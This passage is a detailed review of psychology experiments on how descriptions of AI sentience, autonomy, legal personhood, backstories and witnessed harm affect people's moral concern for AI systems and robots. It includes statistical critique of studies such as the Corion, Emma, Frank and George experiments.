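Describing an AI as able to act on its own increased moral concern for AIs, but it also made people more afraid of them. It raised perceived harm from AI by 0.28 in Experiment 1, about 0.24 in Experiment 3 and about 0.11 in Experiment 4.

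Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm by 0.32 in Experiment 2 but had no detectable effect in the two larger experiments. This is probably because readers in Experiment 2 inferred autonomy from sentience and found the autonomy threatening. Once the text specified how autonomous Corion was, sentience changed perceived autonomy much less and no longer had a detectable effect on perceived harm. Exploratory mediation analyses of Experiment 4 fit this explanation, though such analyses cannot establish causation on their own.

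The results on bans are harder to explain. Describing an AI as sentient increased support for bans on advanced AI in Experiment 2 (*d* = 0.30, *p* = .016), reduced it in Experiment 3 (about −0.15, *p* = .037) and had no significant effect in Experiment 4 (*p* = .869). Pauketat and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's release had changed news coverage by the time of Experiment 3, or that the explicit labels had confused people. Neither the increase nor the decrease returned when Experiment 4 removed the labels. Inferred autonomy can't explain the increase in Experiment 2, because autonomy had no significant effect on support for bans in any experiment. Experiment 4 was the largest experiment and found an effect of almost exactly zero, and the two earlier results may be due to chance.

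Describing the AI as autonomous did not increase support for bans. In a 2017 experiment by Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, by contrast, participants felt more threatened by autonomous robots and were more willing to halt robotics research, according to Pauketat and colleagues. That experiment concerned robots as a group, while the Corion texts described a single office assistant. Support for a ban is also an ambiguous measure. The scale included a ban on developing sentient AI, which people might favor because they fear such AI or because they want to protect it from harm, although leaving that item out did not change the results.

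### Which features matter most in a forced choice

The Corion experiments varied two capacities, while the conjoint experiment by Ladak and colleagues varied 11 features of artificial beings at once. A conjoint experiment mixes features at random to estimate the effect of each one. Each of the 1,163 participants saw seven of the features and judged 13 pairs of beings, choosing which being in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The estimates therefore draw on 30,238 descriptions.

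The effects are differences in the chance that participants picked a being, averaged over its other features. Unless otherwise noted in the table, each difference is between beings that had a feature "to a great extent" and beings that had it "not at all".

| Feature | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions | 18.4 |
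| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Humanlike body, compared with no body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
| Has a complex program | 9.1 |
| Intelligence, "to a great extent" compared with "somewhat" | 8.4 |
| Made for companionship, compared with three other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |

An effect of 22.1 points means that participants picked a highly expressive being about 61 percent of the time and an unexpressive one about 39 percent. The effects of moral judgment and emotion expression did not differ reliably, and both were significantly larger than the effect of emotion recognition, the next largest.

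Emotion expression counted for about twice as much as autonomy in the conjoint study, whereas sentience and autonomy had similar effects on the moral scales in the Corion experiments. These results don't directly conflict, because the methods differed. The conjoint participants judged the beings themselves, so no spillover was required, and they had to choose between them, so even small preferences counted. Ladak and colleagues also described beings as expressing emotions rather than feeling them, because some people think that no AI could feel. Participants could therefore have favored the expressive being because they believed it had feelings or because they found it more appealing.

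Ladak and colleagues argue that moral judgment, cooperation and the two emotional features ranked high because people see AI as a threat, and so grant the most consideration to machines that show good intentions. That fits the finding that Corion's autonomy made AI seem more harmful, but the conjoint experiment did not measure threat. A simpler explanation is that people favor whatever seems human. When the team asked 20 further participants to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked beings with features that made them seem more human. Concern about suffering would not by itself predict this ranking, since trying to avoid damage, arguably the behavior closest to a sign of pain, had only about half as much effect as acting on moral judgments.

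### What experts think about AI consciousness

Unlike a novelist, who can decide that a character feels, someone campaigning about real AI systems can report only what the evidence supports. At present, that means reporting what experts think and how unsure they are. In the closest experiments to this, participants imagine that experts agree about a future machine.

*Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, by Ali Ladak and the social scientist Lucius Caviola, reports five experiments with 3,455 participants. Caviola described the main one in a podcast interview, PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*. More than 1,000 Americans imagined working in the year 2100 and meeting a warm, slightly shy new colleague named Emma in a one-hour video call. They then learned that Emma was an AI and rated from 0 to 100 to what extent it had real feelings.

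People given no further information rated Emma, on average, only slightly above ChatGPT, whose rating Caviola recalled as about 10. A second group also read that all experts, including philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers, agreed that Emma definitely had feelings. This raised the ratings significantly, but they stayed well below those for an ant, at around 45. Other groups read the same expert verdict with added details, such as a year of close friendship or that Emma was an exact digital copy of a human brain. Even when Emma was described as a copied brain in a humanlike body, Emma's rating only matched the ant's.

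Corion's readers were much more willing to accept its feelings, with an average rating of 69 out of 100. The questions and stories differ too much for a precise comparison, but the difference makes sense because Corion's feelings were a fact of the story, so rating them partly tested reading comprehension. In Emma's story, experts believed that Emma had feelings, and participants could disagree with them. People can also disagree with attempts to persuade them about real machines, such as the video about robot minds in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025). The effect of 2.91 on perceived sentience is therefore a poor guide to how much real evidence or expert testimony would change beliefs.

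The main results of the Emma experiment also cover only mind perception. Expert agreement made people somewhat more inclined to think that an AI had feelings, but it is unknown whether they would also have thought its treatment mattered more.

Real experts are less favorable than the unanimous ones in Emma's story. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) reports that experts widely agree that current chatbots are not conscious, or hold that the evidence is inconclusive. But in the interview with PRISM, Caviola described a survey of 67 experts, which he ran with Brad Saad, in which the typical respondent put the chance that conscious computer systems are possible in principle at 90 percent and the chance that one will exist by 2050 at 50 percent. People who study the subject may be unusually inclined to take it seriously, although Caviola said that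 AI researchers recruited through their conference publications gave similar answers. Only about 23 percent of the public think that AI consciousness is possible in principle.

An accurate message would tell most people that today's systems probably feel nothing, but that future ones may well feel something. The first point could lower concern among those who already suspect that their chatbot is conscious, and the second could raise it among those who had dismissed the idea of a conscious AI.

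There seem to be no randomized tests yet of how such a message affects moral concern for existing AI. The closest is the game in *Moral Concern for AI*, in which 498 Americans could earn a little extra money by harming a chatbot. They were told beforehand that experts could not rule out that it might suffer. But Caviola described this warning as part of the standard instructions, so the game can't measure its effect. That would require a second group that played without the warning. If uncertainty about a real system changed moral concern by about 0.15, half the effect of certainty about Corion, each group would need some 700 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

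## Explaining that legal persons need not be human

Advocates who say that an AI deserves protection because it can feel must first convince people that it can. Advocates who argue from law avoid that dispute. A legal person is any entity that can hold legal rights and duties. Legal persons include corporations and a river in New Zealand, which few people believe have feelings. Lima and colleagues tested whether learning such facts makes people more willing to give rights to robots and AI. The European Parliament had already considered a legal status for advanced robots in 2017, mainly so that the robots could be liable for damage they caused.

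### Four sets of cards

The team recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and analyzed the answers of 1,270 of them. Participants rated statements about the 11 rights from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) before and after reading six to nine illustrated cards from one randomly chosen set. Reading took 98 seconds on average.

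| Card set | Main point | Participants | Effect on average support (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-human examples | Entities such as corporations and the Whanganui River already hold legal rights | 306 | 0.44 |
| General principle | Legal personhood is not limited to natural entities | 296 | 0.28 |
| Scholarly disagreement | Scholars don't agree on what an entity needs to qualify as a legal person | 286 | 0.14 |
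| Human examples | Women and slaves once lacked rights that other people had, and children still do | 382 | 0.13 |

The non-human examples raised average support by 0.41 points on the five-point scale, and the human examples raised it by 0.13. The next table gives the results for each right, averaged over all four card sets.

| Right | Before | After | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruelty | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.03 (not significant) |
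| Free speech | −0.39 | −0.18 | 0.15 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | −0.41 | 0.12 |
| Choice of occupation | −0.74 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| Pay | −0.80 | −0.51 | 0.22 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | −0.51 | 0.22 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | −0.55 | 0.21 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | −0.57 | 0.22 |
| Life | −0.96 | −0.67 | 0.24 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | −0.66 | 0.25 |

Opinion did not shift overall from opposition to support for any of the rights. Among people whose average answer across the rights was opposed at first, about 17 percent were in favor on average afterwards. But some people near the midpoint will cross it by chance when they answer the same questions twice, so this percentage means little without the number who crossed in the other direction.

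Among people who read the non-human examples, the largest gains were for the rights to enter contracts, sue and be sued, and hold assets (0.55 to 0.60 points). Corporations have all three rights, and the cards mentioned that corporations can sue and sign contracts. The effect also extended to rights the cards didn't mention. If the overall gain of 0.41 is a simple average across the 11 rights, the other eight rose by about 0.35 points on average.

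The wording of the statements affected support about as much as the cards did. Before people read any cards, "Valid contracts can have robots as parties" drew more support than versions that made the robot the subject of the sentence, by at least 0.46 standard deviations. The most effective card set raised support for the same right by 0.44 standard deviations. The "can" wording may have drawn more support because it sounds like a claim about what the law allows, which people could accept without wanting robots to enter contracts.

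### Separating persuasion from repeated questioning

The experiment had no untreated group, so it can't separate persuasion from the effects of answering twice. Lima and colleagues argue that demand effects were minimal, since participants spent long enough on the cards to digest them and the changes were consistently positive. The second reason is weak, because a demand effect would also raise the ratings consistently.

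Careless answering could also explain part of the change. For nine of the ten rights that people opposed, average opinion moved between 27 and 37 percent of the way to the midpoint of the scale. If about a third of participants had answered the second round at random, the averages would have moved similarly. But random answering would also have lowered support for protection from cruelty from 0.17 to about 0.11, whereas it rose slightly. A more charitable explanation is that people learned how flexible the law is and became less sure of their objections.

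Comparisons between card sets are more informative, because chance decided who read which set and every group answered twice. The non-human examples beat the human examples by 0.28 points, and the paper's figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.97, so

*d* ≈ (0.408 − 0.128) / 0.97 ≈ 0.29.

The standard error is at most about 0.08 if people's average ratings in the two rounds had a correlation of at least 0.5, which is likely for the same questions a few minutes apart. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The non-human examples lead the general principle by only about two standard errors, so that ranking is less certain.

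The slavery cards changed opinion least, although anyone who reads about slavery between two questionnaires on robot rights can probably guess the hoped-for answer. This suggests that the content of the non-human examples contributed to their effect, though demand effects could still differ between card sets if some made that answer more obvious.

A more serious problem is that Lima and colleagues excluded people after they had read the cards, if they failed a comprehension question more than once. Each set of cards had its own question. If the computer gave each set to a quarter of participants, final groups as uneven as 286 and 382 would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The questions probably differed in difficulty, and those about non-human legal persons may have excluded more of the people who rejected the idea. If so, the comparison between sets would exaggerate the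 effect of the non-human examples by an unknown amount.

Lima and colleagues also report that people with friendlier attitudes to robots changed their minds more. But they measured those attitudes at the end of the survey, so the cards may have made people friendlier towards robots.

The researchers repeated the study with 164 people whom the survey firm Qualtrics recruited to match the US population in age, gender and region. The two samples ranked the 11 rights similarly, with a correlation of 0.86 before the cards and 0.66 after them, which supports the findings about which rights Americans favor or oppose. The repeat study is little help in judging the cards, because with about 41 people per set, it had only about a one in four chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 between two sets.

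### Legal precedent and past exclusion

The non-human examples support the argument that an entity needs neither a human body nor a mind to be a legal person, so being a machine does not rule a robot out. The human examples support a different argument, that societies once denied rights to people who deserved them and may be making the same mistake with robots. This second argument works only if robots resemble those people in whatever made the exclusion wrong, and anyone who thinks robots feel nothing will probably reject the comparison.

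Lima and colleagues suggest that the human examples had little effect because they included no non-human entity. The examples may also have weakened the message. Children still can't vote, so a reader could conclude that society may withhold rights even from those who plainly matter. Other readers may have found it offensive to compare machines with slaves.

Precedent shows that the law can recognize robots as persons, but gives no reason why it should. *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* criticizes analogies with animals and companies because they suggest a single ranking of entities by similarity to humans.

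Opponents of AI rights can use the same precedents. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that the rich have used corporate personhood to gain privileges and escape accountability, and that technology investors now want to extend personhood to robots. The article also lists disputes over personhood from early 2026: a New Zealand politician introduced a bill to recognize whales as legal persons, a coalition of indigenous tribes granted personhood to the Colorado River, and Puerto Rico's governor granted legal personality to zygotes. People who associate personhood with abortion or corporate power may react to the cards differently than the 2020 participants did. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that most of their cards favored one side and call for tests that include opposing arguments.

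### Supporting a right without caring about its holder

Corporations show that an entity can have legal rights without attracting moral concern. Scholars Strategy Network's *Corporations, Animals, and Legal Personhood* argues that corporations have no moral standing because they lack consciousness, and that their rights come entirely from the law. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes this "fictional" personhood from personhood for beings with fundamental rights as full members of society. The corporate examples on the cards are precedents only for fictional personhood, which people could accept for robots just to make lawsuits easier.

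Psychologists have found a similar divide in people's feelings about companies. Four experiments in *Corporations are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) found that people felt anger at companies that did wrong but no sympathy for companies that were wronged, because they thought companies could form intentions but not feel pain. *The Psychology of Corporate Rights* (Mentovich, Huq and Cerf, 2014) found some evidence that people grant rights to companies in order to protect individuals.

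But support for rights can reflect a belief that the holder has a mind. Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* describes research by Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan in which people rated the average corporation about as similar to a person as an ant. Participants who had to argue that corporations have minds were then willing to grant them, on average, more than one additional right. Quintelier's (2022) *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too* found that people gave more moral standing to firms that looked after their customers, workers and suppliers than to firms that pursued profit, partly because the caring firms seemed more capable of feeling. The examples of non-human legal persons, however, gave readers no reason to think that robots have minds.

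Some people may support a robot's legal rights because they want to punish it. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human in medicine or war. Participants wanted to punish the machines but opposed letting them hold assets, with an average rating of −0.96, almost the same as in the card experiment. Those who more strongly wanted to punish the machines were slightly more willing to let them hold assets (*r* = 0.11). The correlation is weak, but one would expect it to be negative if support for this right mainly expressed sympathy.

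The right to sue and be sued is especially hard to interpret because it combines a protection with a liability. *Decomposing Legal Personhood* proposes that the law let an entity have one without the other. In the card experiment, people who became more favorable to this right may have wanted robots to be able to defend their own interests in court, or to be able to sue a robot after an accident.

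Protection from cruelty is the right closest to moral concern, and it was the only one that the cards did not significantly affect. Lima and colleagues suggest that support was already too high to rise much, but an average of 0.17 leaves more than 1.8 points of room on the scale. A likelier reason is that a corporation's power to sign contracts has no bearing on whether it is wrong to hurt a robot. A question about moral concern in both rounds would have tested this directly. (Some of the same researchers later ran experiments with AI-generated art.)

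Even support for protecting robots from cruelty may not express concern for the robot. *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* (De Graaf, Hindriks and Hindriks, 2022) surveyed 439 people in the United States, Europe and Asia about 20 possible rights. Answers about protection from abuse correlated more with answers about access to energy and software updates than with answers about voting or owning property. De Graaf and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought of abusing a robot as damaging someone else's property. In the card experiment, before participants saw the cards, support for protection from cruelty was at least 0.39 standard deviations lower when the statement described it as the robot's right.

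Survey questions about legal status can also understate moral concern. The editorial *Should Robots Have Standing?* describes a survey by Martínez and Winter in which only about a third of American adults were likely to favor legal personhood and standing for AI, even if it were sentient. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* describes a separate survey of 500 law professors, in which just over a third saw a reasonable legal basis for giving sentient AI standing. Some of those who said no may still think a sentient AI's suffering would matter, but prefer to protect it without making it a legal person, as anti-cruelty laws protect animals.

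## Giving a robot a name and a story

People who work or live with robots often name them. *Feeling with a robot* (Schömbs, Klein and Roesler, 2023) quotes a bomb-disposal operator who called his robot Elly and coaxed it along from the controls, and the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner who called it "my BABY". Such cases can't show whether a name makes people care about a robot or whether people name the robots they already care about. Darling and colleagues therefore gave some people a robot with a backstory and asked them to hit it.

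### Striking Frank with a mallet

The robot was a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. The team recruited 101 people through university mailing lists and told them only that the study was about human-robot interaction. Each participant watched the toy, which either moved around a small enclosure or lay still.

About a third of the participants then read a profile of "Frank", who is friendly but easily distracted, likes the color red and played with some other bugs last week. Another third read an impersonal history of an "object" that had been around the lab for a few months, got out of the building last week and "has been behaving oddly ever since". The rest read nothing. The experimenter then placed the toy on a board with a hidden magnet, which held it still even if it had been moving before. The experimenter handed the participant a mallet and told them to strike "Frank"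 or "the object".

The outcome was the time between the end of the instruction and the blow. It averaged 5.44 seconds after the personal story, 6.06 seconds after the impersonal history and 3.53 seconds with no story.

Darling and colleagues scored anyone who refused to strike as one second slower than the slowest person who did. This doesn't affect their significance tests, which use only the order of the times, but a few refusals can considerably raise a small group's average, so the order is the better guide. The reported test statistics imply that a randomly chosen person from a story group hesitated longer than a randomly chosen person from the no-story group about 62 percent of the time, which corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.4.

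The *p*-values were just under .045 for the personal story and .047 for the impersonal one, but both tests were one-tailed. A one-tailed test measures how often chance alone would produce a difference this large in the predicted direction. It excludes equally large differences in the other direction, which halves the *p*-value. The team had predicted longer hesitation, but a cute profile could also have made the request seem like a joke and sped people up. Two-tailed tests would have given about .09 for each story, or about .05 for the two stories combined. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that the stories had an effect.

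The difference came mostly from the robots that had been still.

| What participants had watched | Hesitation with a story | Hesitation with no story | One-tailed *p* | Estimated chance that a story reader hesitated longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still robot | 6.45 s | 2.58 s | .004 | 73% |
| Moving robot | 5.05 s | 4.44 s | .38 | 53% |

The result for still robots remained significant after a correction for four comparisons. Darling and colleagues suggest that some people disliked the insect-like movement, or that the toy's simple behavior fell short of what the story had led them to expect. But the six groups had only 16 to 18 people each, and the contrast between still and moving robots could be due to chance, since the gap between 73 and 53 percent has a standard error of about 12 points.

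### A past without a personality

The impersonal history worked as well as the personal one. Its average hesitation time was slightly higher, and the estimated chance that a reader hesitated longer was 62 percent for both. This counts against the idea that a name, the word "he" or a favorite color makes people hesitate. In both texts, the robot has spent months at the lab, moves around and had an adventure last week. That shared history may be enough to make people see it as a particular individual rather than one toy among many.

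However, the comparison is imprecise because, with about 33 people per story, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. The impersonal history also gives the object some character, since an object that escapes and then behaves oddly sounds a little like a troubled animal. A name could still have an effect with a duller history.

### What a pause before the blow measures

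Darling and colleagues interpret the hesitation as empathy, based mainly on a personality questionnaire. Participants rated their own empathic concern (a general tendency to feel compassion), how readily they become distressed when others are in trouble, and how readily they identify with fictional characters. Those in the upper half on empathic concern hesitated for 6.39 seconds on average, and those in the lower half for 3.55 seconds (*p* < .005). The other two traits made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment with videos of robot abuse, however, people's reactions were related to how readily they identified with fictional characters.

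The stories also seemed to affect compassionate people more. Among participants who had watched a still robot, empathic concern correlated with hesitation at 0.37 for those who had read a story and −0.12 for those who had not, and this interaction was significant (*p* < .044). If the pattern is real, trait empathy is a moderator, a characteristic that changes how strongly an intervention works.

The evidence for this is weak. The team ran the analysis only for still robots, where it had already found the largest effect. About 17 of those participants had read no story, so the 95 percent confidence interval for their correlation runs from roughly −0.57 to 0.38, which includes the correlation for story readers. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after striking the robot, which may have changed how they rated their own compassion.

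A story might also make people hesitate because it makes the toy seem more valuable or sophisticated. Darling and colleagues reply that this would not explain why compassionate people hesitated longer, but compassionate people may also take more care with other people's belongings. The team also cites a project whose founders held that people place a high emotional value on objects with backstories. If the founders are right, a story might make people reluctant to smash a mug. An experiment that gave a mug and a robot the same history could show how much of the effect is specific to robots.

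Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people why they hesitated to hit a robot. Participants spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a talking humanoid robot 120 centimeters tall, and were later told to hit it hard once on the head. The experimenter stopped them once they stood up to do it. Only three of the 65 people interviewed had refused.

| What participants mentioned | Number out of 65 |
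|---|---|
| Needing time to take in the task | 30 |
| Dislike of destroying property | 30 |
| Cost of the robot | 25 |
| Disbelief at, or attention to, the heavy mallet | 18 |
| A feeling of connection to the robot | 16 |
| Worry about how the robot might react | 13 |

Participants could give more than one reason, and some reasons concerned the robot itself. About half described Pepper as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain. But 37 people said they hadn't wanted to hit the robot and agreed because they thought the experiment required it, so compliance was a poor guide to how people felt. The ten people who spoke of a bond or friendship did not score significantly higher than the rest on an empathy questionnaire, although only a very large difference would be detectable in a group that small.

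These interviews show that the length of a single pause reveals little about concern for a robot. They cast less doubt on a comparison between randomly assigned groups. Everyone in the Hexbug experiment faced the same mallet and the same odd request, so those can't explain why story readers waited longer. A rival explanation has to involve something that the story changed. The story may have made the toy seem more valuable, though it was cheap enough that the team gave every participant one as thanks. It may also have made the order more surprising, since being told to hit Frank is stranger, and may take longer to digest, just after reading that he likes to play. Some people did describe sympathy, including one who felt it because, like Frank, they had been at the lab for only a few months.

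### Petitions, donations and dilemmas

Schömbs and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered experiment that involved no violence and gave all 180 participants a text to read. Half read about a robot called Charlie, who lives in the lab, likes helping people and enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends last week. The other half read a technical description. Everyone then solved an online puzzle by copying 63 moves from a video of a robot, either Pepper or an industrial arm. Afterwards they could sign a petition to get the robot a new sensor, write in its guestbook or move on.

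Charlie's story made almost no difference to this choice. Of the 90 people who read it, 57 signed the petition or the guestbook, compared with 54 of the 90 who read the technical text. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points fewer to 18 points more. On a questionnaire about empathy for the robot, scored from 0 to 4, the story's readers averaged 2.06 and the technical text's readers 1.86, a *d* of about 0.27 (*p* = .071). This difference would have been significant with the one-tailed test that Darling and colleagues used. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest, and both are compatible with a small positive effect on empathy.

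One possible reason for the weak result is that Charlie's story did not make the robot's capabilities seem significantly more humanlike in the manipulation check. Another is that the technical text also gave the robot a past, mentioning when the lab bought it and how efficiently it had worked the week before. If a history matters more than a personality, the effect may have been weak because both groups read about the robot's history.

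Neither outcome measures only moral concern. One questionnaire item, about being upset if someone treated the robot disrespectfully, comes close, but others were about things like sharing the robot's excitement. People could also sign the petition because they wanted a better tool.

A personal description can even backfire. Onnasch and Roesler (2019) described a humanoid NAO robot in either humanlike or functional terms, had people work with it, and then let them donate money to save it from malfunctioning. In the first of two experiments, people who had read the humanlike description gave less. Schömbs and colleagues report that they gave slightly more in the second experiment, which explained what the repair was for. The humanlike description may have distracted people from the robot's practical need, so an appeal that uses one may still have to explain what would help the robot.

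Schömbs and colleagues also summarize two earlier experiments. In one, researchers introduced a robot to children as either a friend or a tool, then interrupted a game and asked whether the robot should be allowed to finish. The friendly introduction did not have the predicted effect, and several children explained that adults were allowed to put a robot away. The other experiment came closest to measuring moral concern. Participants decided whether to sacrifice a human, a humanlike robot or a machinelike robot to save a group of people. They were less willing to sacrifice an agent described in humanlike terms, whatever it looked like. This shows that a description can affect how people weigh one robot's survival against human lives, at least in a hypothetical case, but not that they came to care more about other robots.

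### Short stories, films and robot narrators

Frank's profile is only a few sentences long, and fiction might have a stronger effect. The factory-worker article was longer, but everyone in that experiment read it, so its own effect is unknown. Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, had 75 people read a short story, a leaflet or nothing before they met a humanlike robot called Telenoid. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than either other group did. According to OnFiction (2015), they also found it more appealing. The comparison with the leaflet suggests that the story did something that information about the robot did not. But the experiment measured eeriness and liking, not moral concern, and people can like a robot without thinking it would be wrong to scrap it.

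In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, a film about an aging jewel thief and his service robot, or another recent science fiction film without robots. Those who saw the robot film reported a clearer idea of what such robots could do, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 points about 16 days later. However, their willingness to use a service robot was only 0.16 points higher at first and 0.12 points higher at the follow-up, and neither difference was significant.

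Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect. The film gave people a clearer idea of robots, people with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that robots fitted their lives and principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use robots. As is usual in mediation analysis, the last two links are correlations and may not be causal. Even a real effect on willingness to use a robot would not be an effect on moral concern, since people can want a robot servant without caring how anyone treats it.

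A robot can also tell its own story. In Spitale, Okamoto and colleagues' (2022) *Socially Assistive Robots as Storytellers that Elicit Empathy*, 46 students listened to a small humanoid robot tell three stories, either in the first person or as stories about another robot, Danny. In one, a companion robot longs to leave the bedroom where its owner keeps it, breaks into three pieces while trying to escape, and is repaired by its tearful owner. Another is about a service robot that loses the use of its arms, and the third involves a lonely autistic boy.

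| Story | Empathy score, first person (8–40) | Empathy score, third person (8–40) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot kept in a bedroom | 25.32 | 21.96 |
| The robot that loses the use of its arms | 25.37 | 22.83 |
| The lonely boy | 26.23 | 25.33 |

First-person narration made the largest difference when the narrator was the one in trouble. Spitale and colleagues report a significant effect across the three stories (*F* = 5.44), but that figure matches a calculation that treats each person's three scores as coming from three different people. People who empathize with one story tend to empathize with the others, so the evidence is probably weaker than it appears. In their abstract, they also report more empathy for robot characters than for human ones, but the boy's story had the highest average in both versions.

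The empathy score combines ratings of whether the robot's emotions were genuine, whether the listeners shared those emotions, and whether they could identify with the situation. The first rating measures mind perception, and none measures views on how people ought to treat a robot.

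## Watching a robot being harmed or helped

In most of the experiments described so far, participants first learned something about the robot's mind, such as that Corion could feel or that Frank liked to play, and researchers then measured how they responded. Philosophers usually argue in the same order, starting from the claim that a being can suffer and concluding that it is wrong to hurt it. Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) proposed in *The Harm-Made Mind* that people also reason in the opposite direction. When they see someone commit an apparent wrong, they conclude that there must be a victim who can suffer.

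The proposal builds on the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people recognize a moral act by matching it to a template with two roles, an agent who intends the act and a patient who feels its effects. When someone deliberately hurts a thing with no obvious mind, the patient role is empty, so observers fill it by assuming that the target can feel pain, and perhaps then that it has other mental capacities. Psychologists call this dyadic completion. Ward describes it as morality creating minds, rather than minds creating morality, in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*.

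In four experiments, people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state after learning that someone had intentionally harmed it. A fifth experiment found the opposite for a conscious victim. According to Live Science's *Don't Hurt That Robot!*, participants who read that a woman named Sharon was physically abused by her boss thought she was less aware and less able to feel pain than did participants whose story contained no abuse. Ward and colleagues concluded that harm leads people to see more mind in beings that seem to lack one and less in beings that plainly have one.

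If this account is right, people first disapprove of the act and then see more mind in the robot as a result. An increase in perceived mind would then show that people thought the act was wrong, but not that they value the robot more than before. Distress at seeing abuse is different from both, since people can wince at an act they consider harmless.

### Stabbing a robot named George

The most informative test for robots is a pair of preregistered replications in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024). The first had 429 participants and the second 677, all recruited through Prolific. Participants read about George, a complex social robot. In one version, a man named Dr. Richardson frequently re-oils George's circuits, and in the other he frequently stabs a scalpel into George's sensors.

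The first experiment used the original 2013 wording, in which Dr. Richardson is the caretaker of the robot George and envies George's creator. This left it unclear whether the intended victim was George or the creator. The second experiment therefore changed the story so that Dr. Richardson is the creator and knowingly harms George out of boredom with the upkeep.

The 2013 text had also described the robot as having surprising emotional capabilities, and Wieringa and colleagues suspected this had inflated the original effect. They told half their participants that George could detect and show emotions and the other half that he could not.

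| Agreement that George can feel pain (1–7) | Stabbed | Re-oiled |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, George shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| Experiment 1, George shows no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Experiment 2, George shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Experiment 2, George shows no emotions | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the pain ratings in both experiments (*p* = .014 and *p* < .001). The effects, converted from the reported *F* values, are about *d* = 0.24 and 0.29, both below the smallest effect in the 2013 paper (0.38). Describing George as emotional had much larger effects, about 0.59 and 0.80. This description did not reliably strengthen the effect of harm, although in Experiment 2 harm raised the ratings by 0.59 points when George was described as emotional and by 0.23 when he was described as unemotional.

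Participants still doubted that George could feel much pain. Even the highest average score, for a stabbed robot that shows emotions, was more than a point below the neutral score of 4. Harm mainly made people less likely to choose "strongly disagree", but most still disagreed.

The comparison group read about a man, Dr. Richardson, who looks after his robot, George, so the effect is the difference between reading about abuse and reading about care. Wieringa and colleagues recommend adding a group in which Dr. Richardson does nothing to George.

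### How harm could raise and lower perceived mind

Participants also rated George on 18 other capacities, such as feeling fear and making plans. Dyadic completion predicts that harm should raise these ratings as well, by way of perceived pain. A mediation analysis of Experiment 2 runs roughly as follows:

1. Harm raised the pain rating by about 0.41 points.
2. Among people who had read the same version, each extra point of perceived pain went with about 0.49 points more perceived mind. By this route, harm should have added 0.41 × 0.49 ≈ 0.20 points.
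3. Perceived mind actually changed by −0.01 points.
4. The model therefore gives harm a direct effect of −0.01 − 0.20 = −0.21 points, which comes from something other than perceived pain.

Experiment 1 gave a similar result, with an effect of 0.13 points through pain, a direct effect of −0.18 and a total effect of −0.05. The direct effect was significant in both experiments. It appeared in ratings of George's capacity to feel, but not reliably in ratings of his capacity to think and act.

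Wieringa and colleagues offer three explanations for the negative route. People may deny a victim's mind to make the harm seem acceptable, as many meat eaters do with animals. They may first react as if the robot were a victim, then reason that it isn't one. In earlier research on offensive but apparently harmless acts, people saw fewer victims when they had time to think than when they had to answer quickly. Or people may find it eerie when a robot seems to have feelings, and denying its mind may make it less eerie. *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* (Grundke, Stein and Appel, 2023) found similar opposing effects on how much people liked mistreated robots.

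However, the negative effect could simply be a result of confounding, as could the supposed advantage of staying objective about the emulated factory worker. People who are generous to robots will rate both George's pain and his other capacities highly, even if reading about the scalpel affects only the pain ratings.

The total effect doesn't depend on the mediation model. Its 95 percent interval in Experiment 2 runs from −0.17 to 0.15 points, which rules out an increase of more than about 0.14 standard deviations. The replications therefore support the theory's first step, that harm leads people to attribute pain, but provide no evidence that harm made people see more of a mind in George overall.

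### Judging the man who holds the scalpel

Participants rated the stabbing 2.33 in Experiment 1 and 2.72 in Experiment 2 on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right), compared with about 5.1 for the re-oiling. They also rated Dr. Richardson as much less kind and helpful when he stabbed George (*d* ≈ 1.5 and 1.1). Reading about abuse changed people's opinion of the abuser several times as much as their opinion of the robot's capacity for pain.

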